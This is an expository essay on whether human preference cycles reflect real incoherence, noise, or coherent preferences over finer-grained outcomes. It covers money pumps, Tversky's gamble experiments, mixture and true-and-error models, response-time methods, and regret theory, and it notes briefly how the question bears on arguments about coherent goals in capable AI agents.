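# Human intransitive choice: real incoherence, or coherence over richer outcomes

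## Cyclic choices and what counts as an outcome

A person has a preference cycle when they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This violates transitivity, the condition that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Most theories of rational choice treat transitivity as a basic requirement. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have collected many cases of cyclic choice, some observed and some invented, but they disagree about how to interpret them. The chooser may have no consistent ranking, may have one but have made a mistake while answering, or may have a consistent ranking of outcomes that the labels A, B and C don't describe in enough detail.

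The dispute bears on some researchers' prediction that capable AI agents will tend to have coherent goals. They argue that an agent with no consistent ranking does worse by its own standards. If human cycles are real, they look like a counterexample to that argument. If the cycles disappear when outcomes are described in more detail, few patterns of choice may count as incoherent.

### Options, outcomes and utility

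The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person holds one thing to be better than another. Whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or carve a sculpture. The wood is an option, meaning something she can pick, while the warm room she ends up with is an outcome, described as fully as the theory requires.

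Most of the problem is deciding how fully to describe an outcome. Coarse outcomes include only the goods or end states a person obtains, while fine outcomes also include feelings, rejected alternatives, history or reasons. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) takes the finest view, treating a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome in such a way that the chooser acts as if maximising the expected value of those numbers. If an option X may lead to several outcomes, its expected value is

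EU(X) = p(o₁)·u(o₁) + p(o₂)·u(o₂) + …

where p is the probability of each outcome and u its number. The chooser prefers X to Y exactly when EU(X) is the larger. He need not do any sums in his head; his choices only have to come out as they would if he did.

No such function fits a cycle. Gustafsson has an example from the academic job market of 1955. A candidate can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. When two salaries are $500 apart he goes by prestige, so he prefers full to associate and associate to assistant. When they are $1,000 apart the money wins, and he prefers assistant to full. A utility function would therefore need

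u(full) > u(associate) > u(assistant) > u(full),

and the number for the full professorship would have to exceed itself. Bringing in chance is no help, because for a certain outcome the expected value is just u of that outcome and the contradiction stands. A ranking from best to worst, by contrast, is easy to number: give the worst outcome 1, the next 2, and so on up.

Donald Davidson defended the demand that preferences be representable by numbers by comparing preferring with measuring length, in a 1976 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He asked what it would mean to put a number on a length if "longer than" were not transitive. The comparison persuades only those who already think of preferring as a kind of measuring. A more practical objection to cyclic preferences is that they give no guidance. If all three contracts are on offer at once, the candidate prefers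 another to whichever one he picks.

### Maurice and the two homes

The professor's cycle looks like a defect in how he compares jobs. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome described a man whose cycle sounds sensible. Filipović (2024) presents the case, with the man's reasons, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*.

Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because visiting cities bores him. He prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, even though it still frightens him, because he doesn't like to be a coward and it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering. He doesn't consider it cowardly to choose Rome over mountaineering, because he thinks of that choice as cultured. So he prefers home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering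 to home.

Each of the three preferences has a plausible reason behind it. Filipović points out that similar cycles can be built from any two or more features that the chooser cares about, provided they clash in some pairings and not in others. Here, cowardice is a consideration only in the choice between home and the mountains.

Broome's way out is redescription. "Home" is one option, but Maurice can end up at home in two conditions that he values very differently. Split that outcome in two and a single ranking appears, here with arbitrary numbers attached:

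| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Home, having refused Rome | 4 |
| Rome | 3 |
| Mountaineering | 2 |
| Home, having refused the mountains | 1 |

These values fit all three of his choices without a cycle. Between home and Rome, home is worth 4 and Rome 3, so he stays home. Between Rome and the mountains, Rome is worth 3 and the mountains 2, so he goes to Rome. Between the mountains and home, the mountains are worth 2 and home is now worth 1, so he goes climbing.

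The repair makes transitivity a weaker constraint. Maurice's pattern violates transitivity on the coarse description but not on the fine one, and the same move, used without limits, would remove any cycle. In Maurice's case, the split at least reflects a difference most people would recognise outside decision theory, namely whether a choice is cowardly.

### A money pump, trade by trade

An agent who cares only about plain goods cannot defend cyclic preferences by counting "home" as two different outcomes, and those preferences seem to expose him to a money pump. This is a series of trades, each acceptable to him, that returns him to where he began with less money. Frank Ramsey had the basic idea in the 1920s, and Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes worked it out in 1955.

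The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a version with a stamp collector. She prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and she will pay 10 cents to exchange any stamp for one she prefers. She walks into a shop with stamp A.

| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | 10 cents |
| 2 | C | B | 20 cents |
| 3 | B | A | 30 cents |
| 4 | A | C | 40 cents |

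After the third trade she has her original stamp back and 30 cents less. The fourth trade starts the cycle again. If she started with three dollars, she loses all of it in ten cycles, even though the dealer never lied to her or knew anything about the stamps that she didn't.

The example assumes that the collector can combine stamps and money into packages and has preferences between the packages. It also assumes that, however much she has already paid, she would always pay some sum, even a very small one, for the next exchange. If at some point no price is low enough, the pump stops. She also treats each offer as if it were the last. Gustafsson shows that a collector who knew the whole sequence in advance would make the first trade and refuse the second, though he also constructs other sequences meant to exploit her despite this foresight.

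Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, separates two claims that the money pump story treats as one. The first is that a person with cyclic preferences is open to exploitation, and the second is that being open to exploitation makes him irrational. Critics have disputed both. Mongin adds that the classic argument applies only to cycles of strict preference, and there are milder ways to break transitivity. For example, a drinker might be offered a thousand cups of coffee, the first with no sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the last. If he can't taste a single grain, he is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, yet he may clearly prefer the first cup to the thousandth. His indifference is intransitive, but he has no cycle of strict preferences that a dealer could exploit.

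Maurice is a harder target than the stamp collector, since the home he would pay to leave is not the home he paid for.

### Three readings and what each predicts

Suppose, then, that someone in the ordinary world is seen to choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

The first possibility is real incoherence. He cares about A, B and C themselves, and his preferences among them form a cycle, perhaps because he applies a rule pair by pair as the professor did. "Incoherence" here means only that no ranking fits his preferences. Some philosophers think this need not be irrational. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that transitivity constrains rational people only in some cases, and Filipović would keep outcomes coarse and give up transitivity as a universal rule.

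Or the cycle may be noise, meaning that a person's answers vary when he faces the same choice again. On this reading, he has a ranking, and one of his three answers didn't match it. Whether that is possible depends on what preferences are. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining them by choice, and on that definition a choice can hardly fail to match a preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgment that explains choices and is distinct from them, so a person can choose against his preference by mistake.

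The remaining possibility is that the chooser, like Maurice, has coherent preferences over finer outcomes, and the observer has described those outcomes in too little detail. At least in principle, an observer can distinguish the three readings by repeating the choices, explaining the cycle to the chooser, or offering him trades.

| Reading | Same choices repeated | Cycle explained to the chooser | Trades offered round the cycle |
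|---|---|---|---|
| Real incoherence | The same cycle returns | He can name no relevant difference within an outcome; he withdraws a choice or is stuck | He pays at each step and agrees that he is back where he began, poorer |
| Noise | The cycle usually breaks up, and his most frequent answers form a ranking | He calls one answer a slip and corrects it to fit that ranking | He usually refuses a trade before completing a lap |
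| Finer outcomes | The same cycle returns while the circumstances stay the same | He stands by all three choices and says what the description left out | He may pay, but denies that he is back where he began |

Random error alone can produce cyclic choices. Suppose a man's true ranking is A, B, C, and he answers each pair wrongly one time in ten, independently. He produces the cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" when he gets the first two pairs right and the last one wrong, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%. The opposite cycle requires two errors and one correct answer, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.9%. He therefore produces a cycle 9% of the time, while someone who chose by flipping coins would do so 25% of the time. A single observed cycle is thus weak evidence of anything beyond random error.

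Repetition is far more informative. If this man has shown the more common cycle once, the chance that he shows it again on the next round is still only 8.1%, whereas a person with a stable cycle should repeat it nearly every time. The same probability applies to the money pump. Starting with A, he has to accept C by mistake and then choose correctly twice, so (ignoring any effect of the fees) a dealer can take him through the full cycle about one time in twelve. The direction of the cycles is weaker evidence of cyclic preferences than it looks. In a group of people who share this man's ranking and error rate, one cycle would appear nine times as often as its reverse even if no one held a cyclic preference.

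Noise is also different from limited perception. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who takes less sugar whenever he can't taste a difference. He can tell one lump from three, and he prefers the sweeter cup. So he chooses one over two, two over three, and three over one every time. His limited sense of taste is part of the cause, but his choices don't vary, so averaging over repeated choices will not produce a ranking.

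Repeating the choices does not distinguish an incoherent chooser from someone like Maurice, because both will choose the same way again. Asking for reasons helps a little, but people can make up a reason once they see that they need one. A reason offered after the fact should therefore count for less than one that yields a new prediction.

The cowardice explanation of Maurice's choices can be tested. Suppose he came back last week from a hard climb, so that nobody, himself included, could now think it cowardly of him to stay home, and he again has to choose between the mountains and home. If cowardice was what distinguished the two home outcomes, he should stay home this time, because he ranks home without cowardice above Rome and Rome above the mountains. If he still chooses the mountains, cowardice was not the explanation. Gustafsson likewise holds that a choice between mountaineering and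 home without cowardice is possible. But the test depends on how the outcomes are described. If the top-ranked outcome is "home, having refused Rome", nobody can offer it to Maurice against the mountains, because turning down the mountains would give him "home, having refused the mountains" instead.

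## The case that people hold cyclic preferences, and the reply that they are only noisy

Maurice is fictional, so we need experiments to find out how often real people choose in cycles. Since a single cycle may be a slip, an experimenter has to offer the same person the same choices many times.

The psychologist Amos Tversky ran the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Several earlier studies had looked for reliable violations of transitivity and found none that were statistically significant, so he tried to design a set of choices that would produce them, rather than test whether preferences are transitive in general.

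### Five gambles

Each of his gambles offered a chance of winning some money and otherwise paid nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

From gamble a to gamble e, the prize falls by 25 cents a step, the chance of winning rises by 1/24, and the expected winnings rise slightly. Tversky printed the prize on each card as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so his subjects could compare prizes exactly but had to compare chances by eye. He guessed that some of them would ignore a small difference in chance and act on a large one.

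In a first session, eighteen Harvard undergraduates chose three times between each pair of neighbouring gambles and three times between a and e. Tversky kept the eight who usually took the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but usually took e, which had better odds, over a. These students returned once a week for five weeks and faced all ten pairs four times in each session, or 20 times in all. Tversky mixed in other gambles to make their earlier answers harder to remember, and at the end of each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

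To allow for noise, Tversky counted x as preferred to y when a person chose x more than half the time. Under that definition, transitivity becomes a condition known as weak stochastic transitivity:

if P(x,y) ≥ ½ and P(y,z) ≥ ½, then P(x,z) ≥ ½,

where P(x,y) is the probability that the person picks x from the pair. Occasional slips cannot break this condition. If a man ranks the gambles a, b, c and errs on fewer than half of his answers to each pair, the majority of his answers will still match his ranking in every pair, however many single cycles he produces on the way.

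Six of the eight students broke the condition. The first subject chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but he chose e over a 85% of the time. All the violations were in the direction Tversky had predicted, and by his statistical test, those of five students were too large to put down to chance.

Critics have objected to how he selected subjects. The main experiment used fresh choices, so the selection does not invalidate the result for any one student. But it does make "five out of eight" a poor estimate of how common cycles are. Five out of the 18 who first turned up is more useful, though even those 18 were choosing between gambles designed to encourage cycles.

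### How a threshold produces a cycle

Tversky explained the pattern with a rule he called a lexicographic semiorder. The chooser looks at the odds first. If they differ by more than some threshold, he takes the gamble with the better odds. If they don't, he ignores the odds and takes the larger prize.

Suppose the threshold is 2/24. Gambles a and b differ in odds by only 1/24, so the chooser goes by the prize and takes a. For the same reason he takes b over c, c over d and d over e. But the odds of a and e differ by 4/24, which is over the threshold, so he takes e over a, and this completes a cycle. His choices among a, c and e also form a cycle. The odds of a and c differ by exactly 2/24, as do those of c and e, which is not over the threshold, so he takes a over c and c over e, but still e over a.

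At each step he ignores a small difference, but the four differences add up to one he cares about. Gustafsson's job candidate followed the same kind of rule, ignoring a $500 gap in salary but acting on a $1,000 gap. In an interview after the experiment, one of Tversky's subjects described his own method in almost the same way.

The rule can be sensible where information is unreliable. An employer who cares most about intelligence, but knows that test scores are imprecise, may treat two applicants within three IQ points as equally intelligent and hire the more experienced one. In Tversky's second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose between college applicants described by their percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. He told them that ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. For the 15 students who passed a screening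 test, he estimated how large a gap in ability each needed before acting on it, then built new profiles around those thresholds. About 31% of the triples of applicants were cyclic. The best-fitting model that obeyed weak stochastic transitivity predicted 20%, and the threshold rule predicted 30%. Each student judged each pair only three times, so the evidence about any single student is weak.

The spacing of the gambles also affected how many people chose cyclically. Among 36 other students who saw three versions of the gambles in a single session, 13 met the original screening standard for cyclic choice with the gambles in the table. Six met it when Tversky doubled the steps in odds, and eight did when he cut the steps in prize from 25 cents to 10. That fits his account, in which cycles arise only when neighbouring gambles have odds close enough to ignore and prizes far enough apart to matter.

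### Cyclic majorities from transitive rankings

In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argued that Tversky's standard, weak stochastic transitivity, can classify someone as intransitive even if they have never had a cyclic preference. The standard makes sense if a person has one ranking and sometimes chooses by mistake, but a person's ranking may also change from one time to another.

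One example is a university teacher who meets a student three times a week. Each time, the student offers her two of three places: the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) or the coffee shop (C). She always picks the nearer one. She teaches in a different building each day, so her ranking of the places changes.

| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A | B | C |
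| Wednesday | B | C | A |
| Friday | C | A | B |

She prefers A to B on Monday and Friday, B to C on Monday and Wednesday, and C to A on Wednesday and Friday. If each day accounts for a third of her choices in every pair, she will pick A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Her majority choices form a cycle even though her ranking by distance can't be cyclic on any single day. Condorcet pointed out in 1785 that the same thing can happen when three voters with different rankings decide by majority.

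Regenwetter and colleagues therefore proposed a test that any mixture of transitive rankings must pass. They called such an account a mixture model: at each choice the person is in some mental state with a transitive ranking, and the state may differ from one choice to the next. Consider the three statements "x is above y", "y is above z" and "z is above x". Any single ranking makes at most two of them true, so across all of a person's rankings the three probabilities can add up to at most 2. Since P(z,x) is 1 − P(x,z), this gives the triangle inequality:

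P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1.

For the teacher, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the highest value that passes the test. A colleague chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90%, and A over C 70%. His majority choices rank A over B over C, but his sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, so no mixture of strict rankings could produce his choices. With up to five options, if every triple passes the test, some mixture of strict rankings fits all the choice probabilities.

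Tversky's first subject violates the inequality. His sum for gambles a, c and e is 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, which is 0.15 over the limit of 1. Because he answered each pair 20 times, that excess amounts to three answers out of 60. For all ten pairs together, Regenwetter and colleagues calculated a p-value of .34, so chance alone would produce a misfit this large about a third of the time. Six of the eight students violated the inequality, but only one did so significantly, and another was borderline.

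Tversky's original statistics were also faulty. Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that he had used the wrong reference distribution, and that only one of his violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant after correction. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky over the 20 years before their article, but fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's correction.

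They then reran the experiment with 18 undergraduates and no screening. Each student chose between every pair of gambles 20 times in each of three sets: Tversky's own with prizes adjusted for inflation, a second set of money gambles with equal expected winnings, and a set with prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. Two of the resulting 54 sets of choices violated the triangle inequality significantly. A test with a 5% false-positive rate could produce two or three such violations by chance.

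Both violations, though, came from the same student, one in each set of money gambles, and both were significant at the 1% level. If the two tests were independent and each had a 1% false positive rate, the probability that any of the 18 students would fail both by chance would be about 0.2%. That figure deserves limited weight because it was calculated after the result was known, but this student is a better candidate for a stable cycle than the overall count suggests.

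Passing the test is weak evidence of transitive preferences in any case. A man who always prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, but gives the wrong answer a third of the time, would make each of those choices two-thirds of the time, exactly as the teacher does, and so would pass. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledged that a mixture of cyclic preferences might also account for their data. They thought the transitive model deserved priority because it permits comparatively few patterns of choice and still fitted nearly all the data.

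### Errors inside a block of choices

In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011), Michael Birnbaum agreed with Regenwetter and colleagues that weak stochastic transitivity is a poor test and that the evidence for cyclic preferences was unimpressive. But he argued that the triangle inequality has the same defect, because both tests use only the percentage of choices in each pair and ignore which answers were given together.

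He imagined an experiment in which two people each complete 100 blocks, and each block presents the same three pairs once.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Answers within blocks | 33 blocks ranking A, B, C; 33 ranking C, A, B; 34 ranking B, C, A | 66 blocks with A over B, B over C, C over A; 34 with the reverse cycle |
| A over B | 66% | 66% |
| B over C | 67% | 66% |
| C over A | 67% | 66% |
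| Triangle sum | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The two people's choice percentages are almost identical, and both sets satisfy the triangle inequality, even though the first person never gives a cyclic set of answers and the second always does. We could distinguish them only by looking at the records of each block, and Tversky's data no longer survive in that form.

Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, assumes that a person's true preferences, which may be transitive or cyclic, stay fixed within a block but may change between blocks. The person sometimes answers against these preferences by mistake. The errors are independent, and each pair can have its own error rate.

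The experimenter can measure the errors without assuming transitivity by presenting each pair twice in the same block. The preference has not changed in between, so the two answers differ only if the person erred exactly once. The probability of that is 2e(1 − e), where e is the error rate for that pair. If someone gives different answers to a pair in 18% of blocks, his error rate for that pair is 10%, since 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

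Once the error rates are known, the model predicts how often each pattern of answers should appear. Call the error rates for the three pairs e₁, e₂ and e₃. If a person's true ranking is A, B, C, the chance of the answers "A over B, B over C, C over A" is (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)e₃, the chance of two correct answers and one error. If he truly holds that cycle, the chance of those answers is (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)(1 − e₃), the chance of no errors. The researcher then looks for the mixture of true patterns that best predicts the observed frequencies and checks whether it has to include a cycle.

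Birnbaum analyzed made-up data in which one cycle appeared in 71 of 200 blocks. The choice percentages for the individual pairs easily satisfied the triangle inequality. The best true-and-error model with only transitive preferences predicted about 49 such blocks. A model in which the person truly held the cycle two-thirds of the time and an ordinary ranking the rest predicted 71.

The disagreement is over whether a person keeps the same ranking throughout a block of choices. Regenwetter and colleagues treated every answer as a fresh draw from the person's rankings, so that his choice between A and B does not help predict his choice between A and C a few minutes later. They separated related choices with other gambles to make this more plausible, but Birnbaum objected that they had not tested it. If someone who holds the teacher's three rankings equally often draws a new one for every answer,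 he will produce the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A in (2/3)³ of blocks, or about 30%. If he keeps one ranking for the whole block, he will produce the cycle only by mistake. Birnbaum concluded that the available data fit independent errors better than independent choices.

The triangle inequality can also reject transitivity when a person's preferences are transitive. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) drew on Birnbaum's later work to describe a person who always ranks x above y and y above z, but who chooses wrongly 5% of the time between x and y, 5% between y and z, and 25% between x and z. The triangle sum is 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15, so the test rejects transitivity. Butler and Pogrebna reported cycles in real data in 2018 that violated both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality, but Birnbaum argued in 2020 and 2023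 that changing transitive preferences combined with errors could explain them.

### Weighing differences dimension by dimension

The threshold rule also fits some details of Tversky's data poorly. If the error rate is fixed, the rule predicts that a person will choose the larger prize at a constant rate until the difference in odds passes the threshold, and then switch abruptly to the better odds. Tversky's first subject switched gradually, taking the larger prize 81% of the time when the gambles were one step apart, 65% at two steps, 43% at three and 15% at four.

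Tversky had proposed a more general model that allows for this, the additive difference model. The chooser compares the options on one dimension at a time, decides how much each difference matters, and adds up the results. He can end up in a cycle even though he considers every dimension. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020), in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, gave an example for Tversky's gambles. Suppose that a difference of n steps in prize counts for n, while the matching difference in odds counts for 0.4n². The prize difference then counts for more at one step (1 against 0.4) and two steps (2 against 1.6), but the odds difference counts for more at three steps (3.6 against 3) and four (6.4 against 4). The chooser therefore takes a over b, b over c, c over d, and d over a.

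Tversky proved that this model rules out cycles only under narrow conditions. With three or more dimensions, the importance of each difference must be exactly proportional to its size. With two, the importance functions must have the same shape, apart from a change of scale. So if someone compares jobs this way on salary, prestige and location, and doubling a salary difference more than doubles its importance to them, their preferences will form a cycle among some possible jobs.

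Ranyard and colleagues reduced the model to two numbers and fitted it to Tversky's data and six replications of his gambling experiment. In their version, the probability of choosing the larger prize is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₀ + a₁d))).

The person is equally likely to choose either gamble when d = −a₀/a₁. If this value is between one and four steps, his majority choices form a cycle, because he decides by one dimension when the gambles are close together and by the other when they are far apart. Otherwise, his majority choices form a ranking. The round values a₀ = 2.5 and a₁ = −1, chosen for illustration, come close to matching the choices of Tversky's first subject.

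| Steps apart | Larger prize chosen, first subject | Larger prize chosen, illustrative model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 82% |
| 2 | 65% | 62% |
| 3 | 43% | 38% |
| 4 | 15% | 18% |

The model fitted most individuals in the seven experiments very well, and it correctly predicted violations of weak stochastic transitivity for many of them. Many of the people with transitive choices seemed to use a simpler method, choosing by the prize alone or the odds alone.

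Ranyard and colleagues kept weak stochastic transitivity as their criterion, despite knowing the objection to it, because it is transparent and widely used. Their result therefore leaves open that a person's rankings may change from one choice to the next. But the mechanism they propose for the cycles is plausible and needs only two numbers per person, while a mixture over all 120 possible rankings of five gambles has up to 119 free weights. The mixture also needs a reason why a student's ranking of the same five cards should keep changing, whereas the teacher's ranking changed because she was in a different building. A follow-up, *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman, 2024), compared compensatory accounts of such choices, in which a big enough advantage on one dimension can make up for a disadvantage on another, with noncompensatory ones like the threshold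 rule.

### Using response times to separate preference from noise

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tried to settle the matter by adding data on how long people take to choose. Their method relies on the fact, documented by psychologists for over a century, that people make easy choices faster and with fewer errors. Errors should therefore tend to be slow, because they happen mostly when a person is close to indifferent.

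Suppose someone faces x and y many times. The method concludes that he prefers x if, for every deadline t, his choices of x made by that deadline are at least as frequent as his choices of y:

X(t) ≥ Y(t) at every deadline t,

where X(t) is the number of times he picked x within time t, and Y(t) the number of times he picked y. If the inequality is strict for some t, the preference is strict. When the condition fails, the method gives no verdict on that pair. A cycle counts as genuine only if every pair in it passes and the resulting preferences run in a circle.

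The condition allows many kinds of noise, including errors that are lopsided or that differ from pair to pair. It requires only that errors in strength of preference average to zero, that the possible strengths have no gaps, and that a stronger preference at the moment of choosing means a faster answer.

The teacher with three classrooms shows how the method deals with changing rankings. Suppose a place is worth 2 to her when it is nearest, 1 when it is second and 0 when it is farthest. On two days she prefers A to B by one point, and on the third she prefers B to A by two points, so on average she prefers neither. She chooses B faster than A because the difference is larger on that day. If the deadline is short enough, she makes more choices of B than of A before it, so the condition fails and the method does not count her as cyclic. Average utilities can't form a cycle, although majority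 choices can even when every ranking behind them is transitive.

This protection depends on her taking longer to choose when the options are more evenly matched. If she answered equally fast on all three days, the condition would hold for every pair, since she makes each majority choice twice as often as its opposite at any deadline. Her preferences would then be classified as genuinely cyclic, even though she ranked the places by distance every time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues claim that no model with transitive preferences, stable or changing, can explain the cycles they identify, but this holds only for people whose response times follow the assumed pattern.

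They applied the method to two existing experiments on simple gambles. In the first (Davis-Stober and colleagues, 2015), 60 people chose between the gambles in each of 20 pairs, 12 times per pair in each of four conditions. In the second (Kalenscher and colleagues, 2010), 30 people in a brain scanner chose between the gambles in each of ten pairs, 20 times per pair.

One participant in the scanner experiment chose the first gamble over the second 55% of the time, the second over the third 80%, and the third over the first 60%. His response times didn't settle the last of these preferences, so the method left undecided whether his cycle was genuine. Another participant had a cycle with majorities of 65%, 90% and 60%. His response times met the condition for all three pairs, so the method counted his cycle as genuine.

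On average, 19% of a participant's violations of weak stochastic transitivity counted as genuine in the first experiment and 40% in the second. The others might be noise or real cycles that the method couldn't confirm, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues regard their count of genuine cycles as a lower bound.

Luck in sampling could still push the count up, because *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (2024) treats a model as explaining a person's data only if it reproduces the observed choice frequencies and response times exactly. The 60% majority in the second participant's cycle was 12 answers out of 20, and somebody tossing a coin 20 times would get at least 12 heads about a quarter of the time. Allowing for chance shrank Tversky's result, and the same allowance is needed here despite the theorem about response times. Lancaster University's repository also lists the study as an unrefereed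 working paper, in a record last changed in December 2025.

### How much cyclic choice is left

Few people show cyclic preferences under strict analyses. Ranyard and colleagues reviewed the later work on Tversky's gambling experiment and put the number at one to three of the 18 students he recruited. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment without screening participants and found cyclic preferences in one of 18.

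The response-time figures count cycles rather than people. Participants violated weak stochastic transitivity on about 21% of the possible cycles in the first experiment and 15% in the second. Multiplying these rates by the shares of violations that counted as genuine gives roughly 4% and 6% of all possible cycles. Where the method could settle every preference in a set of gambles, the proportion of cyclic results ranged from 2% to 40% across participants in the first experiment and from 0% to 50% in the second.

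Indifference could account for some of what remains. Most of these experiments required people to pick one of two gambles, and a person who doesn't care which he gets will give answers that look inconsistent. Regenwetter and Davis-Stober had already let people say they were indifferent, and found that mixtures of transitive rankings, now with ties allowed, again fit the choices. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) showed 308 people in Britain and Germany each of 15 menus of lotteries five times and let them put off choosing at a cost. They tested whether people move closer to a strict ranking as choices repeat, or whether their behaviour as a whole fits a ranking with ties.

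Indifference is a poor explanation for the most frequent cycles that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues identified. In these cycles, a person repeatedly gave up a little prize money for slightly better odds, then reversed those small trades in one large trade, giving up the better odds to get the money back. Tversky predicted cycles in the opposite direction, but a threshold can produce these just as easily if the person ignores small differences in prize but not in odds.

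So noise probably explains most of the cyclic choices in these experiments, but a small number of cycles, more common in some people than others, appear to be stable. The researchers designed the gambles to produce cycles, so none of these percentages is an estimate for everyday decisions. Stable cycles also don't show that the people who have them are incoherent. The experiments describe each gamble only by its odds and prize, but a student may also care how he will feel if the gamble he turned down would have paid more. Regret theory starts from this concern and predicts cycles of its own.

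## Regret as part of the outcome

In 1982 Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, and separately David Bell, published theories in which people anticipate how they will feel on learning what the rejected gamble would have paid, and consider that feeling when they choose. Bell suggested in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982) that expected utility theory may only appear to fail, because describing outcomes in money alone leaves out part of what people end up with. Someone who accepts a lower expected payment to avoid regret is giving up money for something else he cares about.

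### How regret produces a cycle

Regret theory covers choices in which a single event, such as the number on a ticket, settles what both gambles pay. The chooser compares the two prizes in each possible state of the world, and he prefers A to B when

p₁·Ψ(a₁, b₁) + p₂·Ψ(a₂, b₂) + … > 0.

Here p₁ is the probability of the first state, a₁ and b₁ are the prizes in that state, and Ψ(a₁, b₁) is the weight he gives to getting a₁ when he could have had b₁. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, put three conditions on Ψ. Swapping the two prizes changes only its sign, and for sums of money it rises with the prize received. The third condition, regret aversion, is that for any x > y > z,

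Ψ(x, z) > Ψ(x, y) + Ψ(y, z).

One large gap counts for more than the sum of the smaller gaps that make it up. If the two were always equal, regret theory would reduce to expected utility theory and cycles would be impossible.

Take three equally likely states and three gambles.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the chooser squares each gap but keeps its sign, so that being 2 ahead counts as +4 and being 1 behind counts as −1.

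| Comparison | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | −1 | −1 | +4 | +2 |
| B against C | −1 | +4 | −1 | +2 |
| C against A | +4 | −1 | −1 | +2 |

He prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. All three gambles offer the same prizes at the same odds, so anyone who valued them one at a time would be indifferent among them. The cycle comes entirely from which prize each gamble pays in which state. In each pair, the gamble he rejects would have paid slightly more in two states and much less in the third.

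A person who feels no regret could make the same choices. If he ignores gaps of 1 and acts on gaps of 2, as Tversky's threshold rule allows, he will also take A over B, B over C and C over A. Jonathan Leland proposed a rival to regret theory along these lines in 1998. So even a perfectly stable cycle of this kind would not show that the chooser anticipates regret.

### The same choice three times

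The description of each outcome can include the forgone prize. Someone who takes A over B then faces equal chances of three outcomes: "1, having forgone 2", "2, having forgone 3" and "3, having forgone 1". If he took A over C, the outcomes would be "1, having forgone 3", "2, having forgone 1" and "3, having forgone 2". A is therefore a different option when the alternative is B than when it is C. Someone who prefers A to B and C to A has accepted the first option and turned down the second, so no cycle remains.

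The repair is unusually neat in this example because the gamble he accepts always offers the same three fine-grained outcomes, whether it is A, B or C. The same is true of the gamble he rejects.

| | Small gap | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted each time | 1, having forgone 2 | 2, having forgone 3 | 3, having forgone 1 |
| Rejected each time | 2, having forgone 1 | 3, having forgone 2 | 1, having forgone 3 |

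What looked like a cycle is one preference expressed three times. He would rather risk two small regrets than one large one.

We can define a utility function over these outcomes by letting the utility of "x, having forgone y" be half of Ψ(x, y). The accepted gamble then has an expected utility of (−½ − ½ + 2)/3, or ⅓, and the rejected one has −⅓. This definition works for any choices that follow the regret formula, because the difference in expected utility between the two redescribed gambles equals the sum in that formula.

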